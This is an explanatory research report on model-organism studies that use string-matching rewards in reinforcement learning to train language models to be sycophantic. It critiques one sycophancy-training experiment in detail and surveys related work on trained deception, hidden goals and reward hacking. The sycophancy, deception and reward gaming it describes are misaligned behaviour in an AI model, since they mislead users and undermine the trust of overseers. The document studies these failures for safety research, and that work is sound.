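# What Language Models Learn from String-Matching Rewards in Model Organism Studies

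## Model organisms, string-matching rewards and traits

In AI safety research, a model organism is a language model that researchers deliberately train to show a problem behaviour so they can study it under controlled conditions. Researchers have built model organisms that flatter users, hide abilities, pursue secret goals or state false facts about baking cakes. One simple way to build a model organism is reinforcement learning with a string-matching reward, in which a short program checks each answer for certain words or phrases and training makes answers that contain them more likely. A researcher who wants a sycophantic model, one that endorses what users say even when they are wrong, might reward phrases such as "you're right" and "I agree". If training works, the model writes those phrases more often, but this alone does not show that it has become sycophantic, which is harder to establish.

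The term "model organism" comes from biology, where it refers to species such as the lab mouse and the fruit fly that scientists study partly to learn about other species. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) applied it to AI in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, which proposed building working examples of failures, especially deception, for which the field then had almost no empirical evidence. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the trained behaviour as a "simplified proxy" for undesired behaviours that emerge naturally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), researchers who pick an animal to stand in for human patients tend to go by its symptoms rather than by the causes of the disease. An animal can have the same symptoms as a patient from different causes, and a language model trained to show an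 undesired behaviour can likewise do so for different reasons than a model in which the behaviour emerged naturally.

### What model organisms are for

In *Three types of model organism*, Francis Rhys Ward sorts model organisms by purpose. Worst-case model organisms are used to stress-test safety techniques. A researcher makes a hidden behaviour as hard as possible to find or remove, then tries the technique on it. Natural model organisms come from realistic training pipelines with some plausible alteration, and they show how a failure could arise without anyone intending it. To make a constructed model organism, a researcher optimises directly for the property of interest, using methods that no developer would use on a product, hoping to learn how a system with that property behaves. Readers of the post objected that worst-case and constructed organisms both involve direct optimisation.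 The reply was that a worst-case organism has to be difficult, while a constructed one has to resemble the real thing.

If a team believes it has trained a deceptive model, but the model has only picked up some deceptive-sounding phrases, how much the mistake matters depends on why the team trained the model.

In a worst-case study, mistaking a verbal habit for a disposition to deceive gives false assurance. These studies assume that a technique that defeats the model organism will also defeat the easier real case. But a verbal habit is probably easier to train away than a disposition to deceive, so the technique has passed an easier test than researchers believe. In a natural study, the team wrongly reports that an ordinary training procedure causes deception, and developers may abandon a procedure whose actual side effect was a change of vocabulary. The error is most damaging for a constructed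 organism, which was built specifically to resemble a deceptive model. Any findings about how its deception spreads to new situations, or where in the network it sits, describe the verbal habit instead.

A string-matching reward for a trait usually produces a constructed organism. Hubinger and colleagues place explicit training for a behaviour at the bottom of their scale of realism, where the model shows only that the behaviour is possible. To show even that, the model has to exhibit the behaviour in question.

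### How a score changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing one. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities. The model writes an answer to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the answer a number, and an optimiser changes the model's weights to make the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable. The cycle repeats, often for hundreds or thousands of steps. The model is trained on this number alone, without any explanation of why an answer scored well.

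A single score means little without something to compare it with. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the score an answer should expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, drops that network and compares answers with one another. For each prompt the model writes a group of G answers, the reward function scores them as r₁ to r_G, and each answer receives an "advantage":

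advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Every token of an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token of an answer with a negative one less likely. (A clipping rule limits how far one update can go.)

Suppose an answer gets a reward of 1 if it contains "you're right" and 0 otherwise, and one answer in a group of four matches. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the matching answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each. If two of the four had matched, the advantages would be +1 and −1, so a match gets a larger advantage when fewer answers in the group match.

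If all four match or none do, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the reward on that prompt. *DAPO* (2025), a report on a large reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, identifies this as a practical problem in mathematics training, where a question stops contributing once the model answers it correctly every time. The system therefore discards groups that are all right or all wrong and samples more prompts to fill the batch. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, stress that the number of wrong answers in such a group does not matter, because the update depends only on the spread of scores.

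In a model organism study, if the model uses the rewarded phrase in 5% of its answers before training, about 81% of groups of four answers will contain no match. With 64 answers per prompt, the number *DeepSeekMath* used, the figure drops to about 4%. A phrase that the model never writes can't earn a reward, so string matching has to work by selecting from what the model already does.

### The penalty for moving away from the base model

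The original form of GRPO also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference copy of the model. Here the reference is the base model, which is the model before the training that makes it a model organism. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when the trained model and the base model assign identical probabilities, and it grows as the probabilities become more different. A coefficient β sets the penalty's weight.

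Researchers usually add the penalty because rewards are imperfect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) distinguishes the true reward, which expresses what the researcher wants but cannot be computed, from the proxy reward used in its place. A proxy designed around the starting model's text may become inaccurate once the model writes differently. For example, "You're right" is a fair sign of agreement in an ordinary assistant's answers, but it indicates nothing once a model puts it in front of every answer. The penalty keeps the model's text within the range where the proxy still works. It also slows learning, and some recent projects, including *DAPO*, omit it.

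The mathematics of the penalty has a consequence for what a string-matching reward can teach. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result for the idealised case in which training may choose any distribution of answers y to a prompt x. With β as the weight on the penalty (they write it the other way up), the best possible policy is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) ÷ β )

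The optimum multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends only on the answer's score. With β at 0.1 and a reward of 1 or 0, the odds of a matching answer go up by a factor of e¹⁰, roughly 22,000. But two answers with the same score keep their original ratio. If the base model endorses the user's mistake nine times for every time it corrects it after writing "you're right", the optimum makes that phrase more common but keeps the nine-to-one ratio.

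Actual training only approximates this formula. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the objective, and runs stop early. One set of weights also serves all prompts, so training on one prompt changes the model's unscored answers to others. The formula doesn't predict how the model will answer those other prompts, which is where a trait would have to appear.

### What a string-matching reward is

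The simplest string-matching reward is 1 if the answer contains any phrase from a list and 0 if it doesn't. Variants add up matches or subtract points for forbidden words. *RAIDEN-R1* (2025) used GRPO with a keyword reward to make models better at staying in character. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) rewarded phrases such as "is consistent with" to encourage logical reasoning. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) scored sycophancy with lists of agreeing and disagreeing words.

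String matching takes almost no compute. A keyword check in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, calls no second model during training, because the researchers prepare the word lists once and reuse them at every step. Anyone can read the lists and see exactly what earned a point, and the same answer gets the same score on every run, which makes an experiment easy to repeat.

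The alternatives to string-matching rewards lack some of their advantages. A learned reward model is a network trained on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. It can pick up qualities that no list of strings captures, along with any bias in people's choices. A judge is a language model or a person that reads the answer and labels it by its meaning. Judges can recognise agreement in any wording, but they cost more and make mistakes. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that an empty opener such as "Solution" could get a positive verdict from many strong judge models. Supervised fine-tuning uses no score, and the model instead learns to reproduce example answers token by token. The researcher therefore writes or selects the whole answer, including what follows "you're right", whereas with a string-matching reward the researcher specifies only the phrase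 and the model produces the rest.

When a reward checks only for keywords, the rest of the response can contain irrelevant material. *RAIDEN-R1* found fragments of code, for example, and added limits on the share of Chinese characters and on repeated special tokens to suppress such material.

String matching has a good reputation from mathematics, where a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one. The matched string is more or less what the researcher wants, since a model that reliably outputs the right number has done the task, however it got there. The string "You're right" is a less direct measure of sycophancy.

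### Words, behaviour and trait

A surface pattern is a regularity in the words or format of answers, such as opening with "you're right". A behaviour is what an answer does in its context, such as endorsing a user's claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A trait is a disposition that produces the behaviour across many situations and wordings. One can easily occur without another. "You're right to ask, but the capital is Canberra" contains the rewarded phrase but corrects the user, while "Yes, Sydney" endorses the error without the phrase. A model might also endorse errors about capitals only when a prompt follows the training template, in which case it would show the behaviour but have little of the trait.

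Shapira and colleagues give sycophancy a formal definition that helps here. Let A(x, y), a number from 0 to 1, measure how strongly the answer y endorses the stance that the user conveys in the prompt x. A takes no account of whether the stance is true. Agreement counts as sycophancy only when x belongs to the set of prompts with a false stance, and the sycophancy of a model π is its average agreement on such prompts:

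S(π) = average of A(x, y), over prompts x with a false stance and answers y that π gives to them

Agreeing with a user who is right adds nothing to S, so sycophancy depends on the answer, the prompt and the facts, while a plain phrase list is matched against the answer alone. A researcher can partly correct for this by training only on prompts in which the user is wrong. But on those prompts "agree with false claims" and "agree with everything" earn identical rewards, and a model that agrees with everything also gets the highest possible S. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues more generally that a high rate of the target behaviour is necessary but not sufficient, since the model may produce the output unconditionally, and recommends measuring the rate again on matched prompts without the trigger. For sycophancy, these would naturally be prompts in which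 the user is right.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained its sycophancy organism only on examples in which the user was correct and the model confirmed it, then tested whether the model would also confirm incorrect answers. Because the training examples never showed the model confirming an incorrect answer, a positive result is evidence that it generalised from agreement to sycophancy.

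Some researchers use "sycophancy" more loosely than the formula does, including flattery or approval-seeking that involves no factual error. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring sycophancy and no agreed definition. They suggest narrower names, such as "agreeableness bias", for studies that do not measure how people perceive the answers.

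### Whether the measure captures what it is named after

Psychologists met this problem long ago in tests of intelligence and personality, and they call it a problem of construct validity. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define construct validity for language model benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon the benchmark targets. Of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed, about 81% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, and only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity.

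The classic tests of construct validity compare measurements with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that different measures of one construct should correlate (convergent validity), and should correlate more with each other than with measures of something else (discriminant validity). For example, if a phrase count measures sycophancy, it should correlate with a judge's sycophancy ratings of the same answers and correlate less with measures of politeness.

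*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) sets a stricter, causal standard, under which the attribute must be present in the system and changes in it must produce the changes in the score. This standard is the hardest to meet when a model is trained with a string-matching reward. Before training, a model that wrote "you're right" more often than its peers may well have done so because it was more inclined to agree. Rewarding the phrase adds a second cause, which can raise the count whether or not the inclination changes. The training curve will look excellent in both cases, and a count that was a reasonable measure of the inclination before training can stop being one afterwards.

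A rising reward is therefore compatible with three accounts of what the model learned. It may have learned only the words, so that it produces the listed phrases where training rewarded them but otherwise treats true and false claims as it did before. It may have acquired the trait, so that it now endorses users' errors in wordings and settings that the reward did not cover. Or training may have changed something else, such as by causing a readiness to say yes to anyone, an overly certain tone, or a general loss of ability like the one Wang and colleagues found in some published model organisms.

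## What one string-matching reward for sycophancy pays for

Sahoo wanted to know whether sycophancy damages a language model's calibration, which is the match between how confident the model is and how often it is right. If sycophancy training shifts a model's beliefs towards whatever users claim, and not just its wording, the probabilities it gives to different answers should shift too. Testing this required a sycophantic model, which the study tried to make with a reward computed entirely from word lists. The paper prints the lists, so readers can work out which answers earned points, including some that correct the user.

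### How the experiment worked

The study compared three versions of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The first was the base model. The second, a neutral control, had one round of supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, with the correct answers. The third, meant to be sycophantic, was trained with GRPO on the same questions, but in each prompt a user was "pretty sure" of a wrong answer and asked whether the model agreed.

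Sahoo got the wrong answers by shuffling the questions and giving each one the correct answer to its neighbour. The planted answers were supposed to look believable because they were all real answers to trivia questions. But the one example the paper prints isn't hard for a model to reject, because the user names the actor Keanu Reeves (spelled "Reaves") as the painter of "The Dance Class".

GRPO ran for 750 steps, which is two passes through the questions. It sampled four answers of at most 64 tokens to each prompt, for a total of 24,000 scored answers. The penalty for drifting from the base model had a weight β of 0.1.

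### The two formulas

The main reward depends on the planted answer and two word lists:

- +1 if the answer contains the planted answer or an agreement word, and contains no disagreement word
- −1 if the answer contains a disagreement word
- +0.2 otherwise

The agreement words are "yes", "correct", "right", "agree", "indeed", "exactly", "true", "absolutely" and "of course". The disagreement words are "no," and "no." (with the punctuation), "incorrect", "wrong", "actually", "not correct", "false", "mistaken" and "i disagree". The +0.2 is meant to encourage the model to say something rather than nothing.

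A smaller reward goes to answers that sound certain, because human raters tend to prefer confident answers whether or not they are right:

certainty bonus = the smaller of 0.5 and (number of certainty words present ÷ 11)

Seven of the eleven certainty words also appear on the agreement list: "absolutely", "of course", "yes", "correct", "right", "exactly" and "indeed". The other four are "certainly", "definitely", "sure" and "no doubt". The total reward is the sum of the two parts, so it can't exceed 1.5. The reply "Yes, absolutely, exactly right, indeed, certainly" reaches that maximum without naming any answer.

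### Scoring four answers

Suppose the user has proposed Keanu Reaves and the model writes four answers. The third row of the table shows the opening of a real answer from the base model, printed in the paper as a sample. The other three answers are invented. The scores were calculated for this report from the paper's formulas and do not appear in the paper.

| Answer | What it does | Main reward | Certainty bonus | Total | GRPO advantage |
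|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, that's right" | Endorses the error | +1 | 0.18 | 1.18 | +0.99 |
| "That is not true; Degas painted it" | Corrects the error | +1 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.77 |
| "Keanu Reeves is an actor, not a painter…" | Corrects the error | +0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| "You are right, I was wrong to doubt it" | Gives in to the user | −1 | 0.09 | −0.91 | −1.55 |

"Yes, that's right" scores as intended. "That is not true" gets the full agreement reward because it contains "true" and nothing from the disagreement list. "You are right, I was wrong to doubt it" is very sycophantic but gets the lowest score of the four because it contains "wrong".

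Sahoo writes that corrections like the Keanu Reeves answer receive −1, but the printed formula doesn't always give that score. The sample answer mentions a mistake and suggests Edgar Degas, but the printed part contains no word from either list ("mistake" doesn't match "mistaken"), so it receives +0.2. The planted answer was "Reaves" and the model wrote "Reeves", so the search for the planted answer fails. If the model had copied the user's spelling, the same correction would have received +1, because the formula counts mentioning the planted answer as agreeing with it.

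If these four answers formed one GRPO group, their mean reward would be about 0.37 and the standard deviation about 0.82, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training would make two answers more likely, one that endorses the error and one that corrects it. It would make the other two less likely, especially the one that gives in to the user.

It's easy to find more cases like this. "That can't be right" scores 1.09, and "I'm not sure" gets a certainty bonus for the word "sure". The formula also doesn't specify whether the program matches only whole words or any string of letters. The four answers in the table score the same either way, but the punctuation in "no," and "no." suggests that the program matches any string. In that case, "Yes, it was Al Pacino." would count as disagreement, because "Pacino." ends in "no."

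The base model corrected the user in two of the three training prompts that the study sampled before GRPO, so early groups probably consisted largely of corrections. Within such a group, the reward favours corrections that avoid the listed words. If three answers contain "actually" and the fourth just states that Degas painted it, training reinforces the fourth and discourages the others. The model can raise its reward from −1 to +0.2 by dropping "actually" and "wrong" while still correcting every user. That gain of 1.2 points is more than half of the 2.18-point difference between a blunt correction and "Yes, that's right".

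### Agreement, certainty and falsehood

Better word lists would fix many of these errors, but two problems with the design would remain.

The rewards for agreement and certainty overlap. A model that writes "yes" more often gets the agreement reward and part of the certainty bonus. If its calibration then got worse, the cause could be a habit of agreeing or of sounding sure, and the study has no version trained on only one of the two rewards. Sahoo describes the experiment as isolating the sycophancy component, but that would require a run without the certainty bonus.

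The other is that the user is always wrong, so indiscriminate agreement gets the same reward as agreement with falsehoods. A model that answered "yes" to every question ending in "Do you agree?" would get that reward too. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) includes users who are right about a sum as well as users who are wrong, and it labels a model's repetition of a correct claim "genuine agreement" instead of sycophancy. TriviaQA could easily have supplied such cases, since the correct answers were already in the data. In the sycophancy environment of *Epistemic Traps* (2026), the user also always holds a false belief, which keeps the task simple because every agreement is an error.

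### What the study found

Sahoo tested all three versions on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge, in mathematics, biology, physics, world history and moral scenarios. For each question the study read off the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A to D and took the highest as its confidence. It then sorted the questions by confidence, divided them into 11 equal bins, and compared average confidence with accuracy in each. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap:

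ECE = sum over bins of (share of questions in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

An ECE of 0.1 means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average. The maximum calibration error is the gap in the worst bin.

| Model | ECE (95% interval) | Maximum calibration error | Accuracy | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.097 (0.075 to 0.126) | 0.199 | 55.6% | 0.060 |
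| Neutral | 0.099 (0.081 to 0.130) | 0.213 | 53.9% | 0.037 |
| Sycophantic | 0.103 (0.082 to 0.135) | 0.223 | 54.9% | 0.042 |

The model meant to be sycophantic had a slightly higher ECE than the others. To test whether chance could explain this, Sahoo pooled its results with those of one other model, split them at random 5,000 times, and counted how often the halves differed by at least as much as the real models did. This happened in 38% of splits for the comparison with the base model (p = 0.38) and 41% for the comparison with the neutral model (p = 0.41). Sahoo calls the effect "directional but not statistically significant".

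The last column shows each model's remaining error after a standard correction, fitted to 200 of the questions and applied to the other 800. The sycophantic model ended up slightly worse than the neutral one, 0.042 against 0.037, but this is not convincing evidence for the paper's view that the reward had a lasting effect. The base model, which was not trained on the reward, had the largest remaining error of the three. The paper reports no significance test for the difference of 0.005, and fitting the correction to only 50 questions reversed the order, with errors of 0.077 for the sycophantic model and 0.108 for the neutral one.

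The paper's title refers to a "calibration collapse", Sahoo's term for the state towards which the trend points. *Sycophancy as RLHF Amplification*, an undated course page, omits that qualification and states that after this training calibration "collapses" and the model becomes confidently wrong.

### From the reward to calibration

The most important number is missing. Sahoo did not measure how often the trained model agreed with users who were wrong, so the paper contains no sycophancy rate for any of the three versions. In its place is a chain of assumptions that runs from the reward to the calibration scores:

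1. Training raised the reward. The paper gives the training loss instead, which rose from 0.00007 to 0.016, and takes this as confirmation that the model was shifting. It probably was. The advantages in a GRPO group cancel out, so in the usual implementation the loss mostly reflects the penalty for drifting from the base model, and 0.016 divided by the weight of 0.1 gives a divergence of about 0.16. This is evidence of movement, but not of its direction.
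2. A higher reward meant more endorsement of planted answers. The scored examples show that it could also have meant more corrections worded with "not true", or fewer uses of "actually".
3. More endorsement of planted answers meant that the model had become sycophantic. It might instead have learned to agree with everyone, or to agree when a prompt follows the training template.
4. Sycophancy changes a model's confidence even when nobody has stated a view. The paper doesn't describe the MMLU questions as containing any user's opinion. A model could be well calibrated on plain questions and still give in as soon as a user insists on something false.
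5. Any difference in calibration came from sycophancy. The certainty bonus is one rival explanation. The training method is another, because the control used supervised fine-tuning and the sycophantic model used reinforcement learning.

Using reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B is a concern because it can change the model's test results in ways that have little to do with what the reward was meant to teach. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B improved substantially on benchmarks after reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers, while a Llama model and an OLMo model did not. The paper proposes that training brought out benchmark answers Qwen had already memorised, but the concern remains even if that explanation is wrong.

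If all five assumptions held, a null result would be some evidence that sycophancy has little effect on calibration, or at least an effect too small to detect with 1,000 questions. But one would also expect a null result if the model never became sycophantic, or if it did but had no occasion to show it on the MMLU questions, and the study provides no way to distinguish these explanations.

Sahoo attributes the small effect to the base model's tendency to correct users, which 750 steps of training were not enough to overcome. Sahoo also suggests that the calibration of modern instruction-tuned models may be robust to mild sycophancy training. The first explanation is plausible, though it rests on three sampled prompts. But if it is right, the experiment compared three models that weren't sycophantic, so their similar calibration scores are not evidence of how sycophancy affects calibration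 and don't support the second suggestion.

Sahoo also acknowledges that the study used one model of one size and a deliberately artificial reward, and calls for replication with several random seeds. Sahoo roughly estimates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 questions, or a training signal strong enough to produce a difference of at least 0.02. The paper proposes extending GRPO to 10 or 15 epochs, or replacing it with supervised fine-tuning on answers such as "Yes, you're absolutely right!" followed by the wrong answer. Fine-tuning looks much better than longer training, because it would at least show the model complete endorsements of false claims. More GRPO with the same reward would strengthen whatever the word lists favour, including "That is not true". Either experiment would still need to measure a sycophancy rate.

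Other researchers have taken such measurements. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used the same benchmark, taking 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly. A simulated user then objected to each answer, in 11 wordings, and the sycophancy rate was the share of correct answers that the model abandoned. Running this test on Sahoo's three models would have shown whether the GRPO version gave in more often than the others.

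*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tracked sycophancy during GRPO itself. Of its 40 runs, 20 emphasised a value, such as mentorship, and 20 suppressed one. After 1,000 steps, answers were scored from 0 (a strong challenge to the user) to 6 (explicit validation). The neutral baseline averaged 2.61. Of the runs that emphasised a value, 19 scored above the baseline, and all 20 that suppressed one scored below it. The confidence intervals of 38 runs overlapped that of the baseline, so most of the individual differences could be noise, but the pattern across runs would be very unlikely by chance.

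Researchers can also test the link between sycophancy and confidence more directly, by measuring a model's confidence when a user's false claim is present. Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni do this with a framework called PARROT. They ask a model each question twice, once neutrally and once with an authoritative-sounding false answer, and track how the probabilities of the true and false answers change. Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani, in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, also study confidence when users make suggestions, because a user's suggestion may make a model overconfident in a wrong solution. Neither approach needs a model organism, although a researcher could apply both to one.

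### Other published string-matching rewards

Sahoo's word-list reward appears to be the only published one for making a model sycophantic. Most researchers who build model organisms don't use this kind of reinforcement learning. The sycophantic models in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, for instance, came from supervised fine-tuning on about 20 examples. Leaving out the sycophancy rate is also unusual. Wang and colleagues tabulated the measurements in eleven earlier model organism studies, and all eleven reported how often the model showed the target behaviour.

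Where researchers have used a reward to study sycophancy or deception, they have generally had another model read the answers. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), the reward for sycophancy on philosophical questions comes from a grader model, which judges whether an answer sides with the user's views:

reward = (grader's score for "Yes") ÷ (grader's score for "Yes" + grader's score for "No")

An answer counts as a success if it scores above 0.9. The formula depends on particular words, but the grader produces them, so the model under study can't earn the reward just by writing "yes". *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to grade deception. Supervised fine-tuning guided by those grades could make a model's lies more successful in some dialogues, with no clear change in how often it lied. So a judge's reward can also train something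 other than what its name suggests, and noticing this requires measuring the frequency and the success of lies separately. GPT-5.1 also did the final evaluation, which the researchers acknowledge as a further weakness.

Word lists are more common as one component of a larger reward, usually to discourage something. *DecepChain* (2025) combined a reward for wrong answers with a rule-based pattern checker. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, used GRPO to reduce sycophancy, and one of the five terms in their reward is a penalty for empty agreement:

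penalty = (1 if the answer contains hedging language, otherwise 0) + (probability that the answer implies the user's opinion)

A word-based detector supplies the first half, and a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another supplies the second. This second model can recognise agreement in any wording. The researchers added the penalty because vague, agreeable answers could otherwise score moderately well on the rest of the reward. Even so, without a minimum length, the model being trained drifted towards short, hedging answers, and the researchers had to change the training procedure to stop it.

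Mohsin and colleagues also tested whether the training had changed more than the reward score. Four of their measures reuse parts of the reward's scoring method, so improvement on those is weak evidence of a broader change. But they also ran SycophancyEval, an existing test that applies pressure in ways their training prompts did not, such as suggesting a wrong answer in advance. Sycophancy of that kind fell by up to 17 percentage points.

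Some developers use word lists in ordinary training, without intending to create a trait. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty on words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually", which tend to appear when a model reasons at length in answers that are supposed to be brief. The reward for a correct answer shrinks as the number of these words grows. Near the end of training on mathematics, answers contained an average of 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The difference per thousand characters was proportionally smaller, 0.21 compared with 0.75, so much of the drop came from shorter answers, which the developers wanted.

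Keyword matching can also measure sycophancy in models that were not trained on the keywords. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) uses a program to sort answers to 4,950 opinion prompts into agreement, partial agreement and disagreement, and checks the program's labels against manual ones. This use of word lists is safer than using them as a reward, because the models had no incentive to produce the words. It still depends on sycophantic answers containing recognisable signs of agreement. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes answers that support a user's assumptions by leaving out the evidence against them, without explicitly agreeing. Neither a keyword measure nor a keyword reward would register such answers as sycophantic.

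## The view that the model learned the rewarded words

The simplest account is that a model trained with a string-matching reward learned only to write the listed words on prompts like those in training. Such a model would open with "you're right" whenever a user proposes an answer and asks for agreement, but if the user had proposed Sydney as the capital of Australia, it would still go on to explain that the capital is Canberra. The argument for this account is that a reward computed from words gives equal credit to every way of producing them, so training tends towards whichever way is easiest to reach from the base model. The first claim is true almost by definition, but the second is empirical, and for some models the trait of sycophancy may be easier to reach than the words alone.

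### Equal credit for equal words

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* treats a reward as a compression of what people want, in which many different behaviours get the same score. The survey calls behaviours that share a score an equivalence class, and gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that a flawed reward scores alike. If a reward gives a score of 1 to any response containing "you're right", the top-scoring class includes endorsing the user's claim, writing "you're right to ask" before a correction, and starting every answer with the phrase.

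Collecting more training data doesn't shrink this class, even if a study goes from a hundred scored answers to a million. Lower scores for answers that contain the words but lack the trait would help, but string matching can't give them.

When the reward is tied, the penalty for drifting from the base model can break the tie. Suppose that on prompts with a false claim, the base model writes "you're right" in 10% of its answers, and that 20% of those answers go on to endorse the claim. One way to earn the full reward is to write the phrase every time and otherwise keep the base model's habits. Another is to write the phrase and endorse the claim every time. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, the training objective (reward minus β times the KL divergence) comes to:

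- phrase only: 1 − 0.1 × ln(1 ÷ 0.10) = 0.77
- phrase and endorsement: 1 − 0.1 × ln(1 ÷ 0.02) = 0.61

A model that learns only the phrase scores higher on the objective than one that also learns to endorse the false claim consistently, because consistent endorsement moves the model further from the base model without increasing the reward. The phrase-only model still endorses the false claim 20% of the time, the same rate as the base model when it used the phrase.

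### Why training favours what the base model already does

The starting point matters even in the projects that drop the KL penalty, because training can only reinforce answers the model produces. If the model writes "you're right" in nine corrections for every one endorsement, corrections get reinforced nine times as often, and an early lead like this tends to grow.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much the starting point matters, using a pure string-matching reward. A model earned a point if its output contained an exact film quote about a box of chocolates, with a length penalty to keep it from reaching a match by writing at length. They trained four unmodified Qwen models, then repeated the training on versions they had first fine-tuned to write the quote more often.

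| Model | Quote rate before RL | After RL | Rate before RL, after fine-tuning on the quote | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

Qwen3-8B was the largest of the four models, but it learned nothing from the reward until fine-tuning had taught it the quote. Its size and general ability didn't make up for never having written the string.

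An exception is a reward with many small steps, which can lead a model somewhere it wouldn't have gone by itself. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for strings close to the quote, Qwen3-1.7B went from about 0.5% to nearly 50%. But a list of agreement words offers steps only towards using more of those words, not towards sycophancy.

Even when a reward depends on correct content, a model may learn surface form first. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model through GRPO training on mathematics. They scored its answers strictly, requiring both the right number and the answer wrapper used in training, and leniently, requiring only the right number. Strict accuracy rose sharply in a short run while lenient accuracy moved much less, so much of the apparent progress came from putting answers in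 a form the grader could parse. About 86% of the growth in the internal features they tracked came in the first 50 training steps, and most of those features concerned layout, such as step breaks and the edges of formulas.

The same study also found a real improvement in reasoning. After 2,000 more steps, lenient accuracy had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, and 98.3% of answers had the wrapper. In mathematics, scores still vary once every answer has the wrapper, because the number can be right or wrong. A string-matching reward for sycophancy should not produce a similar late improvement, because once every answer contains a listed phrase, all answers get the same score and GRPO has no differences to reinforce.

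### Extractability and evidence

A model also has to learn when to produce the rewarded behaviour. If every training prompt has a user who is wrong and ends in "Do you agree?", the model could learn to respond to either the user's error or the closing question. Two quantities help predict which of these it will respond to.

In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) tested whether two factors that Lovering and colleagues had studied in supervised fine-tuning also matter in reinforcement learning. The first, extractability, is how easily a feature of the input can be read from the pretrained model's internal representations. The second, evidence, is how often the training data separates the feature the researcher cares about (the target) from one that merely accompanies it (the spurious feature).

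They used PPO to train GPT-2, a small model even by 2023 standards, to continue film reviews. The continuation had to be positive if the prompt contained a target feature and negative if it didn't, and a separate sentiment model supplied the reward. In one task, each review began with a rating out of ten. The target feature was a rating above six, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating.

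To measure extractability, the researchers trained a classifier to detect each feature and computed its minimum description length (MDL). This is the number of bits needed to send someone the labels and the classifier, if they already have the inputs. A classifier that becomes accurate quickly needs few bits, so a low MDL means that the feature is easy to extract. The two measures were:

relative extractability of the target = MDL(spurious feature) ÷ MDL(target feature)

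evidence p = (training prompts with only the spurious feature) ÷ (all training prompts)

Half of the remaining training prompts had both features and half had neither. None had only the target. When p is zero, a model that follows the spurious feature gets the same training reward as one that follows the target, so telling them apart requires testing on prompts with only one of the features.

The models did better on those test prompts when the target was easier to extract relative to the spurious feature. GPT-2 relied on the most extractable target even when p was zero. When the target was harder to extract, the model needed more evidence before it stopped relying on the spurious feature: 1% of prompts in a task about the words "film" and "movie", 5% in the task with ratings, and 50% in a task that involved counting spaces.

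Models often learned to ignore the spurious feature without learning the target. On prompts with only the target, they still did poorly on most tasks with a hard target, however much evidence the training data contained. In the task with spaces, when p was high, GPT-2 apparently learned to write negative continuations for every prompt.

Cruz and colleagues considered one pair of features at a time and left out runs in which the model failed on prompts with neither feature. It's hard to know how well the thresholds would apply to a current model, and the 1%, 5% and 50% figures shouldn't serve as a recipe. The general relationship seems much more likely to hold, since it follows from the reward leaving the choice between features open.

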